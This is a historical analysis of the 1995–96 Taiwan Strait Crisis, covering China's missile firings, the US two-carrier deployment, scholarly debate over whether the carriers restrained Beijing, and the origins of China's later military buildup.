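# The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Crisis and China's Responses to American Military Superiority

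## The crisis of 1995–96, from the Cornell visa to the two carriers

The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Crisis, also called the Third Taiwan Strait Crisis, was a confrontation between China, Taiwan and the United States that lasted from July 1995 to March 1996. China fired ballistic missiles into the sea near Taiwan and rehearsed landings on its own coast to frighten Taiwanese leaders it suspected of moving towards independence. In March 1996, two weeks before Taiwan's first direct presidential election, the United States responded by sending two carrier battle groups, each an aircraft carrier with its air wing and escort ships, towards the island. The election went ahead and no war broke out.

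Two claims in the usual account of the crisis are open to doubt: that Beijing backed down in the face of the carriers, and that it then spent decades building weapons to keep American forces away. Both matter today because a large lead in artificial intelligence might give one power the kind of advantage over another that the US Navy had over China in 1996. Military writers call this overmatch, meaning superiority so great that the weaker side cannot seriously contest the stronger side's operations. The United States had overmatch in the open ocean east of Taiwan, but the top American general was warier of operating within reach of China's coastal weapons, and his caution affected where the carriers went.

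### Taiwan's status and the Cornell visa

Taiwan has had its own government since 1949, when the Nationalist party, the Kuomintang (KMT), retreated to the island after losing the Chinese civil war and kept the name Republic of China. The Communists founded the People's Republic on the mainland. Under Beijing's one-China principle, Taiwan is part of China, the People's Republic is China's only lawful government, and Taiwan must eventually unite with the mainland. The similarly named American one-China policy commits Washington to much less. The United States has official relations only with Beijing and unofficial ones with Taiwan under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979. It "acknowledges" the Chinese position on Taiwan without endorsing it. Under the act, Washington considers any attempt to settle the island's future by force a threat to peace in the western Pacific.

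This arrangement met the minimum needs of all three governments (Gunness and Saunders, 2022). *Averting Escalation and Avoiding War*, their study for the US National Defense University, draws on interviews with 29 American and Taiwanese officials and experts. From 1979 Beijing pursued unification through trade, visits and semi-official talks, though it never renounced force.

By early 1995 the approach was in trouble. Taiwan had ended martial law and one-party rule, and voters could now choose a legal pro-independence party, the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP). President Lee Teng-hui, the KMT leader and the first president born in Taiwan, was seeking a United Nations seat for Taiwan and visiting Southeast Asia on supposed golfing holidays. In January, Chinese President Jiang Zemin proposed negotiations in an eight-point speech. Lee replied in April that the two sides were separate sovereign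 entities and that Beijing must first give up the threat of force.

Lee also wanted to speak at Cornell University, where he had studied. In 1994 a KMT-funded institute signed a three-year, $4.5 million contract with a Washington lobbying firm, which lobbied Congress. In April 1995 the US secretary of state, Warren Christopher, told the Chinese foreign minister, Qian Qichen, that a visa for Lee would be inconsistent with America's unofficial relationship with Taiwan. *The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation* (Ross, 2000), which draws on interviews with American officials and Chinese policy advisers, reports that Christopher mentioned growing support for a visa in Congress but did not suggest that policy might change. The Senate then voted 97 to 1 in favour of the visit, the House backed it unanimously, and on 22 May President Clinton gave way and agreed to the visa. At Cornell in June, Lee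 spoke repeatedly of the "Republic of China on Taiwan". The State Department had received his text only the day before, too late to ask for changes.

The visit set off the crisis, but Gunness and Saunders found broad agreement that it was not the underlying cause. Chinese leaders saw it as the latest in a series of American steps. The United States had sold Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters in 1992, which Beijing considered a breach of a 1982 agreement on arms sales, and had raised the protocol level of its contacts with Taiwanese officials in 1994. Japan and Western European countries might now follow Washington in receiving Lee.

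Beijing therefore wanted the United States to end what it saw as tacit support for Taiwanese independence and to set firm limits on future visits. It wanted Lee to stop campaigning for international recognition, and it hoped to reduce his support in Taiwan. Lee wanted more international standing for the island and a strong result in the March 1996 presidential election. The Clinton administration at first wanted mainly to repair relations with Beijing, partly because it needed Chinese cooperation on arms proliferation and trade. Its officials were also angry with Taiwan for going over their heads to Congress.

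### Why Beijing chose missiles

Beijing began with diplomatic penalties. It cancelled its defence minister's visit to Washington, recalled its ambassador, suspended talks on missile proliferation and detained Harry Wu, an American human rights activist. It also let factories that pirated compact discs reopen.

In *Show of Force*, a study of the army's part in the crisis, Scobell (1999) writes that officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, thought these steps were feeble. In mid-June the party's leading group on Taiwan held an emergency session. Normally one general attended, but this time there were three, including Liu Huaqing and Zhang Zhen, the country's two most senior officers. They told Jiang and Qian that harsher action was due.

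Scholars disagree about how far the generals drove what followed. Gunness and Saunders cite press and declassified intelligence reports that Jiang at first preferred a diplomatic response, while Ross describes a leadership united on the need for force. Among Scobell's Chinese informants, civilian researchers said the army had been the more aggressive party, and military researchers denied it. Scobell concludes that much of the generals' fury was scripted, because their fiercest threats came in early 1996, when they had had months to prepare them, rather than in the summer of 1995, when their anger was fresh.

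The clearest evidence of how the decision was made is a declassified American intelligence report that Gunness and Saunders summarise. The PLA presented several options to Jiang, Premier Li Peng and the two senior generals, who took them to the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body. The committee chose missile firings, which were not the most aggressive option, and the vote was reportedly not unanimous. This evidence suggests that the generals pushed the policy towards force, while the civilians controlled how much was used.

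The PLA had few other ways to apply pressure at short notice. On the eve of the March exercises, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, published Fisher's (1996) tally of Chinese forces in *China's Threats to Taiwan Challenge U.S. Leadership in Asia*. China had 26 modern Su-27 fighters and some 3,000 J-6s, equivalent to the old Soviet MiG-19. Of its 45 conventional attack submarines, 33 followed a Soviet design of the 1950s, and some of those might not have been fit for service. Fisher judged that China could mine ports, attempt a limited blockade or bombard Taiwan with missiles, but could not invade. PLA sources likewise say they told the civilian leaders frankly what the forces could not do.

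Missiles avoided most of these weaknesses. Taiwan had no defence against them, and firing them into empty sea kept Chinese pilots and sailors away from Taiwanese ones. Scobell calls them "almost the ideal option" from the army's point of view, because they showed that China could strike the island and carried little risk of escalation.

### Coercive diplomacy and deterrence

Political scientists call this use of force coercive diplomacy, in which a state uses threats or limited force to make an opponent stop or reverse something it is already doing. Deterrence, by contrast, uses a threat to persuade an opponent not to start something. Alexander George, on whom both Ross and Scobell rely, held that coercive diplomacy needs just enough force to show resolve and make the threat of further force believable. It aims to influence the opponent's will without attacking its forces. It also requires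 an incentive for the opponent to comply, and signals clear enough that the opponent does not mistake a demonstration for the start of an attack.

Ross describes China's actions as coercion, because China demanded changes in existing policies and kept up the pressure until it got a response. He describes the United States' actions, when it eventually used its own forces, as deterrence, because it wanted to discourage further Chinese military action and convince its allies that it would stand by them. Ross admits that the distinction is blurred. A government that wants another to halt a continuing policy is also trying to prevent the next step in it. China was using coercion over Lee's travels and UN campaign, but its warnings against a formal declaration of independence, which Lee had never made, were deterrence.

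### July to December 1995

On 18 July China announced a closure area in the sea north of Taiwan, and over the following days the PLA fired six DF-15s into it. The DF-15, whose export name is M-9, is a short-range ballistic missile with a range of about 600 kilometres. Gunness and Saunders put the area 80 miles from Taiwan, Scobell some 90 and Ross about 100. Fisher, relying on an aviation magazine of that July, counted four longer-range DF-21s and only two M-9s. Six DF-15s is the safer figure, since Scobell gives it independently and Gunness and Saunders checked their account against contemporary American intelligence reporting. Taiwanese officials estimated that $5 billion left the island after the launches. In August 59 Chinese warships held live-fire exercises off the coast of Fujian, the province facing Taiwan, and aircraft flew 192 sorties.

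The American reaction was mild. The State Department said the launches did not contribute to peace and stability. On 1 August, in Brunei, Christopher handed Qian a confidential letter in which Clinton restated existing policy and said future visits by Taiwanese leaders would be "personal, unofficial, and rare". Qian wanted a written public commitment but did not get one. American officials recall that Undersecretary of State Peter Tarnoff repeated the same assurances in Beijing in late August, but Qian later wrote that Tarnoff offered more concrete restrictions, which basically satisfied China.

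Washington then required progress on issues other than Taiwan before it would agree to a summit. China agreed to suspend nuclear energy assistance to Iran, and Clinton and Jiang met in New York on 24 October, though Jiang had wanted a state visit to Washington. American officials believed that the visa dispute was over. According to Ross, Beijing had only set it aside, because Taiwan would elect a legislature on 2 December and China wanted calm relations with Washington while it put pressure on the island.

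That pressure came in two exercises. Jiang and the military leadership watched the first, a series of naval and landing manoeuvres in the Yellow Sea that ended on 20 October. For the second, in November, the PLA set up a special headquarters for operations against Taiwan under General Zhang Wannian and rehearsed a landing on Dongshan Island, south of the strait. Gunness and Saunders report that the November exercise involved 17,000 troops and 300 naval vessels. Fisher, writing soon afterwards, reported about 20,000 troops but only about 40 ships, and noted that a landing by a single division had needed support from civilian vessels.

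The KMT kept its majority on 2 December by two or three seats, winning 85 of 164. The New Party, which favoured closer ties with the mainland, won 21 (23 according to Gunness and Saunders). Beijing took the result as proof that its methods worked. That inference was weak, since a Heritage Foundation team that observed the vote concluded that domestic issues had mattered far more and that the threats had not swayed voters significantly. But Washington had again said almost nothing, so Chinese leaders saw no reason not to hold a larger exercise.

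On 19 December the carrier USS *Nimitz* sailed through the Taiwan Strait, the first American carrier to do so since Washington recognised Beijing in 1979. Accounts of the voyage's purpose still differ. The *Chronology of recent events*, a timeline on a Taiwan advocacy site, treats the voyage, with four escorts, as part of a message of strength. Ross, who interviewed officials of the Pentagon and the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign-policy staff, calls it an unpublicised detour around bad weather. The officials thought that Chinese leaders had not noticed it. Ross's version depends on the word of the people involved, but it is more plausible, because Washington would have wanted Beijing to notice a warning. In late January Taiwan's government told the press about the transit, which made it politically significant whatever its purpose had been.

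American silence had also led the PLA to doubt American resolve. In early January Charles Freeman, a former assistant secretary of defence, told officers in Beijing that the United States would respond sternly to an attack on Taiwan. They answered that it lacked the will. General Xiong Guangkai reminded him that China could now retaliate against nuclear threats, and added, "you care a lot more about Los Angeles than Taipei."

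### The exercises of March 1996

Jiang ordered the next round in January, and the PLA adapted an exercise it had already planned for that year. Chinese leaders expected Lee to win but hoped to cut his margin and make him more careful afterwards. By the end of February the PLA had massed more than 100,000 troops in Fujian.

In early March China announced target zones close to Taiwan's two main ports, Keelung in the north and Kaohsiung in the south. Chinese analysts told Ross that the leadership had considered more distant targets and decided they would be ineffective. The PLA fired three DF-15s in the early hours of 8 March. It was still 7 March in Washington, so some American accounts give that date. Two missiles landed near Kaohsiung and one near Keelung. The PLA fired a fourth towards Kaohsiung on 13 March. Scobell puts the impact areas 30 miles from Keelung and 47 from Kaohsiung, and writes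 that at least one missile crossed the outskirts of Taipei.

The PLA began live-fire air and naval drills at the southern end of the strait on 12 March. From 18 to 25 March it held a joint landing exercise at Pingtan, an island off Fujian at the strait's northern end. It had gathered about 150,000 troops and 300 ships and aircraft, but not all of them took part, and bad weather reduced the landings to small rehearsals.

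Taiwan had good information because two officers in the PLA's logistics department were passing it the plans. Its government, like the Americans, expected a show of force. Its commanders worried more than the Americans about a surprise seizure of one of the small islands Taiwan holds near the Chinese coast, such as Wuqiu or Dongju, so they strengthened the garrisons and told troops to avoid accidents. Lee told a campaign crowd that the missiles carried no warheads, but Zhang Wannian's biography claims that they did.

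### How Washington settled on two carriers

American planning had started in December, when officials first learned roughly what the PLA intended. In late February General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed Clinton on responses to various degrees of Chinese aggression, up to the possible use of nuclear weapons. Several people present recall the president saying they had to do all they could to avoid that.

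On the evening of the first launches, Christopher, Secretary of Defence William Perry and the national security adviser, Anthony Lake, dined in Washington with Liu Huaqiu, a Chinese vice foreign minister whose visit had been arranged beforehand. Perry told him that military action against Taiwan would have grave consequences. Liu assured them that China did not intend to use force, and American intelligence agencies broadly agreed. Gunness and Saunders report that only the National Intelligence Officer for Warning dissented, thinking the PLA might be preparing to close the ports. Perry said that attacking Taiwan would be "a dumb thing" for China to do and that China could not mount an invasion.

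The officials thought the United States should act even if China was not about to attack. They feared that if China fired missiles beside Taiwan's harbours after repeated American warnings and Washington responded only with another statement, Beijing would go further next time and Asian allies would doubt American promises. A stray missile could also start a war that neither side wanted.

Perry first wanted to send a carrier battle group through the Taiwan Strait. Officials from the NSC and the State Department wanted something less provocative, and Shalikashvili preferred to keep the carriers farther from China's coastal weaponry. Perry gave way, and the group agreed to send two carriers instead of one but keep both out of the strait. The second carrier strengthened the signal, and the distance lowered the risk of a clash. Scobell writes that Beijing had apparently expected one battle group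 at most and seemed surprised by two.

The sources disagree about the day of the meeting. Gunness and Saunders describe a breakfast in Perry's office on 9 March and say that Clinton approved the plan later that day. Ross dates the meeting to 10 March. The earlier date fits better with a Pentagon news story from that month, held by DVIDS, the US military's media archive, which says Perry conferred with Lake and Christopher before he left for Latin America on 9 March. The public learned of the plan in stages. On 10 March, Christopher spoke on television of one carrier group moving closer to Taiwan, as Nielsen (1996) reported for National Public Radio in *Taiwan Troubles*. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., China Show Colors in Waters Near Taiwan* dated the decision on the second carrier to late that day. Perhaps the officials agreed on two carriers on 9 March and gave the final order for the *Nimitz*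 a day later, though no participant describes it that way.

On 11 March Tarnoff and Lake's deputy, Sandy Berger, secretly met Taiwan's national security chief, Ding Mou-shih, in New York. They explained the deployment and asked Taiwan to postpone its own exercises and avoid provoking hardliners in Beijing. Ding agreed to the delay. Taiwan had learned about the carriers only after the decision to send them, just before the press did.

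### Where the ships went

The *Nimitz* had by far the longer journey, from the Persian Gulf, and sailed slowly. According to Ross, it was under orders to do so, and Chinese leaders knew this. The Virginian-Pilot (1996) reported that on 22 March, the day before the election, the ship was off Vietnam and still about a day from Taiwan. Gunness and Saunders write that it stayed south of Taiwan, near the Philippines, until after the vote, while Ross writes that it never reached the vicinity of the island. These accounts differ mostly in wording. The popular claim that the *Nimitz* went through the strait in March 1996 seems to come from confusing this deployment with the ship's transit the previous December.

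USS *Independence*, which had its home port in Japan, was the more visible of the two carriers. Gunness and Saunders say that it came from a port visit in the Philippines, but Ross says it came from Okinawa, as Perry did that week. In The Virginian-Pilot of 9 March, Perry already placed the ship near Taiwan, so the order seems to have moved it a fairly short distance. A Navy photograph dated 10 March shows one of its F-14 fighters taking off during operations east of the island. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Carrier Off Taiwan Trails Analysts’ Worries in Its Wake*, a reporter on board gave its position as 230 miles southeast of Taiwan. More than a hundred journalists were on the ship, which suggests that the operation was meant to be seen. The cruiser *Bunker Hill* worked closer in and tracked the missiles by radar, and Air Force RC-135 aircraft recorded the data that the missiles sent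 back to Chinese ground stations.

The historian Douglas Porch calls the deployment the most significant naval display in the area since the 1950s. China protested and carried on with its announced exercises. It is harder to say whether China would have done more without the carriers.

Taiwan voted on 23 March. Lee won a majority in a field of four, with 54 percent according to Gunness and Saunders and 52 percent according to Ross. The DPP's candidate took 21 percent, and the candidate closest to Beijing's position took 15. Many observers thought that Chinese abuse of Lee had won him votes, and many in China thought the carriers had helped him too. Two days after the vote, the PLA's exercise period ended and its troops went back to barracks. On 17 April Clinton visited the *Independence* in Japan and told the crew that their deployment had "helped to calm a rising storm" (Kozaryn 1996, *Clinton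 Says U.S. Stands Firm in Asia*).

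## What the carriers restrained and what they did not

Whether the carriers made Beijing back down, as the usual account holds, depends on what Chinese leaders would have done if the ships had stayed away. Restraint here means military action that Beijing would otherwise have taken but gave up because of American power. It would include a planned PLA exercise that was cut back because of the carriers, but not an attack that nobody in Beijing intended, however likely it looked from Taipei. Concessions are a separate matter, because a government can stop firing missiles and still get what it fired them for.

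### An attack that Beijing had not planned

In January 1996 John Deutch, the director of central intelligence, set up an interagency task force on the strait, chaired by the CIA analyst Dennis Wilder. American analysts told policymakers that the PLA was preparing a show of force. Chinese officials were threatening worse, both publicly and privately, but Gunness and Saunders report that the analysts discounted these threats because the PLA could not carry them out. Taiwan's intelligence services came to the same view, helped by their two agents inside the PLA, who passed on the plans for the exercises and the political instructions behind them.

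Scobell, who worked from Chinese sources, agrees. He writes that the exercises were a strictly limited show of force from the beginning, "with absolutely no plans to escalate to actual war". In his 2003 chapter on the crisis he calls the Chinese leadership hawkish, meaning willing to use threats and military pressure short of war, and reserves "belligerent" for leaders who are ready to fight. Beijing also used Liu Huaqiu, the vice foreign minister, to reassure Washington, a step Scobell describes as unprecedented in the history of the People's Republic. Liu gave his assurance at least two days before the Americans decided to send the carriers, so the carriers cannot have prompted it.

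American power still helped to rule out an invasion before any ship moved. According to Gunness and Saunders, China's leaders, including the generals, knew that a war across the strait would be very damaging and would probably fail, partly because the PLA was weak and partly because the United States was likely to intervene. This did not rule out exercises, because the PLA thought the American military was unlikely to respond to them.

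It is harder to judge whether the carriers protected the small islands near the Chinese coast. Taiwanese officials obtained PLA intelligence reports that proposed seizing some of them if Taiwan retaliated during the crisis, and at one point they believed they had specific evidence of a plan to take Dongju. American analysts thought the PLA could do it but would not risk a wider war for so little. If the PLA did have such a plan, a Taiwanese military response would have triggered it, and the Americans worked to prevent one. The Pentagon asked Taiwan to send a senior operations officer to Washington, where the deputy secretary of defence, John White, told him not to fire the first shot. This advice may have protected the islands as much as the carriers did.

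### What the PLA did after the announcement

The order of events in March counts against the idea that China retreated. After Christopher announced the first carrier group on 10 March, the PLA began its live-fire drills on schedule and fired its fourth missile on 13 March. Two days later, with the *Independence* already off Taiwan, it announced the landing exercise at Pingtan, within ten nautical miles of islands that Taiwan held. The party and army newspapers accompanied the announcement with a joint editorial that again threatened force if Lee persisted or foreigners interfered. The exercises continued until their announced end, and Gunness and Saunders attribute the reduced landings at Pingtan to the weather.

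The PLA had its own reasons to finish the exercises, including testing how well its services could operate together. The carriers may therefore have influenced Beijing even though the exercises continued, but Beijing was willing to be seen ignoring them.

Washington did not push further either. Once the carriers were on their way, officials thought they had secured American credibility, and they sent no new military signals apart from Perry's boasting about the "best damn navy in the world." The NSC and the Pentagon did, however, prepare scenarios in which American forces would fight the PLA.

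### The two tests that China did not carry out

The best evidence that the carriers restrained China at all is Ross's report, in a footnote, that China apparently left out two of the missile tests it had planned. His source is Robert Suettinger, then the NSC's director of Asian affairs. These tests would have sent missiles directly over Taiwan to a zone on its eastern side, which made them the most provocative in the plan. The PLA fired four missiles, though Ross also cites the journalist Patrick Tyler, who wrote that it had readied more than a dozen.

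Ross suggests that Chinese leaders may have decided the earlier tests had already achieved their political purpose, that the American show of force may have made them more cautious, or both. Both explanations are his inferences, and he cites no Chinese source for either.

Some circumstances favour the second explanation. The unfired missiles would have flown towards the side of the island where the *Independence* was operating, and an accident there could have started a war that both governments wanted to avoid. The PLA aimed its fourth launch at the zone near Kaohsiung, which it had already hit twice. By Ross's dates, it then had five days left in its announced test period, which ran until 18 March.

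Other facts weaken the case. Unused days in the test period mean little by themselves, because in July 1995 the PLA had announced a week of tests and finished firing within about four days, although Washington had sent no ships. A missile flight over Taiwan would not have been completely new either, if Scobell is right that one of the March missiles crossed the outskirts of Taipei. The two explanations are also hard to separate. One of Beijing's purposes was to make the United States take its threats seriously, and the two carrier groups were good evidence that Washington did. A Chinese leader could have read the deployment both as a warning and as a sign that the missiles had worked.

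If Beijing dropped the eastern tests before 10 March, the carriers had nothing to do with it. If it dropped them later, we would need a record of the reasons from the Politburo Standing Committee or the headquarters that ran the exercises. It would also help to know whether the tests were a firm part of the plan or only an option. Zhang Wannian's biography, which the PLA's own press published and which Gunness and Saunders found detailed on the planning, shows that such material can appear. Until it does, the argument that the carriers restrained China rests on two dropped missile tests into the sea, and it is plausible but unproven.

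### The story that submarines drove a carrier back

In one Chinese account, the Americans retreated. Su Ge wrote in a 1998 book on American policy and Taiwan that the PLA sent submarines to sea on 13 March, which forced the *Independence* to move another 100 miles from the Chinese coast. Ross traced the citation to an article of 19 March 1996 in a Chinese-language newspaper in New York, which reported that fourteen Chinese nuclear submarines had put to sea. He considers the newspaper uninformed and the story "at best unreliable". American officials uniformly rejected it.

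Officials would probably deny that Chinese submarines drove the carrier away whether or not it was true, so their denials are weak evidence. *The Stability of Deterrence in the Taiwan Strait* (Ross, 2001) provides a better objection, reporting that China could not locate the *Independence* when it was 200 miles from the Chinese coast. If that is right, the PLA could not have chased the ship away. Shalikashvili did want the carriers to keep their distance from Chinese weapons, but he had said so before the submarines supposedly sailed.

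### Who got what they wanted

Ross wrote his article on the crisis to dispute scholars who thought that China had won, including John Garver, in his 1997 book *Face Off*, and Arthur Waldron, writing in *Commentary* the same year. According to Ross, these scholars believed that Chinese force had pushed the Clinton administration to reverse the improvement in its relations with Taiwan and to oppose Taiwanese independence, and they concluded that the United States should be tougher.

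Ross agrees that Washington made several of the policy changes China wanted, but he argues that the United States also succeeded because its own aim was to protect its reputation. After the deployment, Chinese leaders, the Taiwanese and America's Asian allies all concluded that it would still use its forces in the region. Asian governments said little in public for fear of offending Beijing, but Ross found that they generally supported the deployment. He adds that both sides were content to return to the situation of 1994, before the Cornell visa, and that a steadier American policy could have kept them there without a confrontation.

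This argument depends on which American aims one counts. If the aim was to show resolve, Washington succeeded. But by Ross's own account, the administration had also refused in the second half of 1995 to negotiate about Taiwan or make new public statements about it, and it gave up both positions after the crisis.

American presidents had previously given their assurances about Taiwan in confidence. After March 1996, officials in Washington agreed that they had to repair relations with China. In Beijing that July, Lake suggested an exchange of state visits, and in November Clinton and Jiang agreed to hold them in 1997 and 1998. At the Washington summit of October 1997, Clinton told Jiang that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence, a policy of two Chinas, or Taiwan's membership of the United Nations or other bodies open only to sovereign states. These assurances became known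 as the "three no's". When White House and State Department officials repeated them in public, the American government openly said for the first time that it did not support independence. On 30 June 1998, at a discussion in Shanghai, Clinton became the first president to say so in public.

China made concessions in exchange for these statements. In 1997 it gave ground on arms proliferation, human rights and other matters. In 1998 it let Clinton give an unedited speech on Chinese television and agreed with the United States that neither country would target nuclear weapons at the other. It also got less than it had asked for. The Americans never put the assurances into an official summit statement or a fourth communiqué, and the wording was weaker than in Clinton's confidential letter of August 1995. The letter had said that the United States "opposed" independence, but in 1997 the United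 States said only that it did not support it. Beijing did get an American president to say in public, on Chinese soil, what his predecessors had said privately since Nixon.

China also made smaller gains. In January 1996 the administration let Taiwan's vice president, Li Yuan-zu, spend nights in American cities on his way to and from Haiti. A year later his successor, Lien Chan, had to promise not to hold public events, and when his spokesman met reporters at Los Angeles airport, the White House made Lien shorten his stay. Lee could stop in Hawaii in September 1997 only if he made no appointments with state officials. Taiwanese leaders who went to Washington to buy weapons in late March 1996 left without an agreement. In 1997 Stanley Roth, Clinton's nominee as the State Department's senior official for East Asia, told the Senate that Lee's Cornell visa had been a "serious mistake".

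China lost ground on military matters. The crisis alarmed Pentagon officials because they saw how little they and the Taiwanese military had talked to each other. According to Gunness and Saunders, the United States and Taiwan then shared more intelligence and held a regular dialogue on how each would act in a war, and arms sales continued. The Pentagon also began to treat a war with China over Taiwan as a planning priority, and Congress took more interest in missile defence for the island.

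Chinese leaders knew about these drawbacks and thought the result justified them. They reasoned that milder steps would not have got Washington's attention, and the sequence of events partly supports this, since ten months of diplomacy had produced only private assurances. In June 1996 Premier Li Peng said that Americans had "come to realize the importance of China", and those who believed this did not think they had backed down.

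### Reassurance alongside the threat

A threat deters a government only if holding back leaves it better off than acting. If Chinese leaders had believed that Taiwan would move to independence whatever the PLA did, they would have had much less reason for patience, and the two carriers could have made matters worse. The Chinese foreign ministry warned of this in March 1996, saying that if the Taiwanese took the deployment as support for splitting China, "that would be very dangerous."

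The Clinton administration also put pressure on Taiwan. At the secret meeting in New York on 11 March, Sandy Berger asked Taiwan's leaders to delay their exercises, reduce their campaign for a UN seat and lobbying of Congress, and coordinate their policy towards the mainland with Washington. An American involved in these events told Gunness and Saunders that the Chinese embassy learned the reason for the meeting and did not complain. The Taiwanese side suggested ways to calm relations, including a return to semi-official talks and closer economic ties. After the election, Taiwan postponed live-fire exercises on the offshore island of Mazu, and Lee said that a full agenda would keep him from travelling abroad for some time.

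Beijing therefore got part of what it wanted from Taiwan through American pressure on Lee, while the carriers were still in the area. Chinese leaders could see that an attack would bring in the United States, and that the pressure on Lee had given them less need to attack. Ross treats this reassurance as necessary for deterrence to work. He argued in 2001 that as long as Taiwan did not declare independence, China had already met its most important aims, and that its demand for unification was a matter of face, for which it would not risk a war.

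The two messages also worked against each other. Washington had left it unclear whether it would defend Taiwan if the island provoked an attack, and that doubt had made both Beijing and Taipei careful. Ross thinks the carriers removed much of that doubt. Many Taiwanese now expected American help no matter who started a conflict, so Washington found it harder to talk their leaders out of provocative diplomacy.

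### The state-to-state dispute of 1999

Lee soon abandoned his caution and resumed the campaign for a UN seat. In July 1999, shortly before senior negotiators from the two sides were due to meet, he described relations between Taiwan and the mainland as a "special state-to-state relationship". His aides said they had discussed the phrase for more than a year and that Taiwan could no longer accept the one-China formula. The statement went further in substance than anything he had said at Cornell.

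Beijing cancelled the meeting, held large exercises in Fujian and repeatedly sent military aircraft across the midline of the strait, the unofficial boundary between the two air forces. Ross mentions no missile launches towards Taiwan. The American reaction also differed from 1995. Clinton telephoned Jiang at once to reaffirm his commitment to the one-China policy. The State Department held Lee responsible for the break in talks and expected him to clarify his statement, and Clinton postponed a visit to Taiwan by defence officials who were to discuss arms sales. When he met Jiang in New Zealand in September, Clinton warned him against using force and said that Lee had "made things more difficult for both China and the United States".

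Two developments may explain China's milder conduct in 1999. After the carrier deployments, Chinese leaders had more reason than in 1995 to expect American ships. The American president was also doing within days what they had spent ten months in 1995 and 1996 trying to make him do. Ross stresses the second and treats the 1999 outcome as a benefit of China's earlier coercion. Both favored restraint, so the episode cannot show how much each one mattered.

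### Why China seldom used force afterwards

Ketian Zhang's cost-balancing theory, set out in the *Introduction* to *China's Gambit* (2023), is one general explanation of such choices. Zhang argues that China coerces another government mainly to gain a reputation for resolve, which will deter other countries from defying it. Its leaders weigh this benefit against two costs. The economic cost depends on how much China needs the target's markets, supplies and capital. The other cost, which Zhang calls geopolitical backlash, is the chance that other states will form or strengthen alliances against China, together with the immediate risk of military escalation with a great power.

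From this, Zhang expects China to coerce when it badly needs to show resolve and the economic cost is low. When the need and the cost are both high, she expects it to coerce only over the most important issues, such as Taiwan and Tibet. When the backlash would be severe, she expects it to prefer sanctions, coast guard patrols and other non-military means. Zhang counted 67 cases of Chinese coercion between 1990 and 2020. Only nine involved military force or threats of it, though half of those in the 1990s did. *Calculating bully* (Zhang 2018), the doctoral thesis behind the book, describes China as a "cautious bully" that used military coercion less as it grew stronger.

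The theory helps explain why China fired the fourth missile in March 1996. A government that fires missiles to prove its resolve would undo the effect if it stopped as soon as American ships appeared. Under the theory, the carriers may also have made the risk of escalation with a great power much harder for Beijing to dismiss. On that reading, their main effect came after the crisis, when Chinese leaders next weighed the use of force.

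The evidence for this effect is mixed. China turned away from military coercion in disputes across Asia and Europe, including many where no American carrier had ever appeared, so its growing dependence on trade must explain much of the change. According to *Coercion in Cross-Strait Relations*, the book's chapter on Taiwan, the operations of 1995–96 were the largest military coercion in any of Zhang's cases because Taiwan is a "core interest". But if an issue's importance can outweigh the costs, the theory offers little help in judging how large a cost the two carriers imposed. China also later returned to military coercion against Taiwan, holding exercises in response to a 2022 visit by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives.

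### What Chinese leaders came to expect

The carriers most clearly changed how China expected the United States to act. In January 1996 PLA officers had told Freeman that Washington lacked the will to fight for Taiwan. Ross wrote that, as of 2001, Chinese leaders had assumed since the deployment "that a war with Taiwan means a war with the United States". Some popular Chinese military authors still claimed that sinking one American destroyer would scare the rest away, but senior officers criticised them. PLA analysts credited the United States with escalation dominance, the ability to win at whatever level of violence the two sides reached.

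Ross argues that Chinese leaders knew they would lose a war with the United States, and with it their access to American markets and capital and perhaps the party's hold on power. This could deter them from attacking Taiwan only if they also believed that the United States would intervene, and in his account the carrier deployment of March 1996 convinced them that it would. His evidence comes largely from interviews with Chinese policy advisers between 1996 and 2000. Some of them may have told an American professor what they wanted Washington to hear, but articles published in 1999 by two Chinese scholars, Shi Yinhong and Ye Zicheng, support the same conclusion.

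The new expectation even affected Beijing's firmest commitment, to use force if Taiwan declared independence. Ross found that a few well-informed Chinese had begun to question it. In quiet, limited discussions, they considered milder responses that would be less likely to bring in the United States, such as shows of force in place of an attack. Everyone involved saw that failing to act after a declaration could damage China's credibility in Asia and the government's standing at home. In *Navigating the Taiwan Strait*, Ross (2002) argued that the United States could go on deterring a Chinese attack for decades, as long as Taiwan did not declare independence.

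The carrier deployment angered many Chinese, especially those who knew that Beijing had promised in advance not to attack, and it reminded them of the foreign gunboats of the nineteenth century. Ross reports a consensus among urban and elite Chinese that the United States had become a "semi-enemy". The PLA concluded that any war over Taiwan would bring in the United States, so it had to prepare to fight American forces.

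## How much of China's military buildup the crisis caused

In the usual account, the crisis also caused China's long military buildup. *Reflections on 25 Years Ago* (2021), a retrospective from the Global Taiwan Institute, a Washington think tank, says the crisis "spurred a period of near-annual double-digit percentage increases in China's defense budget".

China's counter-mobilization, its sustained national effort to remove or get around America's military advantage, has at least three possible causes. The first is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in six weeks. China adopted a new military strategy in January 1993. The second is the deployment of American carriers during the Taiwan crisis in March 1996. The third is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, after which Beijing is thought to have begun a crash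 weapons programme. If the carriers caused the buildup, China should have made its main decisions after March 1996, and for reasons that concern American intervention over Taiwan.

### The Gulf War and the strategy of January 1993

For most of the 1980s the PLA prepared to hold off a Soviet invasion from the north. In 1988 it turned to "local wars", limited conflicts on China's borders and coasts, but its planners had not worked out how to fight them or with what forces. *China's Post-Cold War Challenges and the Birth of its Current Military Strategy* (Lai, 2016), which uses the memoirs and official biographies of the generals involved, describes an army with weapons based on 1940s and 1950s technology, poor pay and low morale. In March 1988 Chinese warships overwhelmed a small Vietnamese flotilla in the South China Sea within minutes, but they had to leave at once because Vietnam's fighter-bombers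 could reach them and China's own fighters could not.

The Gulf War made these weaknesses look dangerous. Chinese air defence specialists studied why Iraq's defences had collapsed. Iraq had relied on Soviet systems from the 1960s and 1970s, which the Americans knew in detail. The coalition jammed Iraqi communications and destroyed key sites with cruise missiles and stealth aircraft, after which Iraq could no longer organise a national air defence. General Zhang Zhen, who then ran the PLA's National Defence University, called the coalition's victory "a great revolution in the history of military thought". Jiang Zemin took part in the specialists' discussions in June 1991 and argued that China needed offensive weapons as well as better defences.

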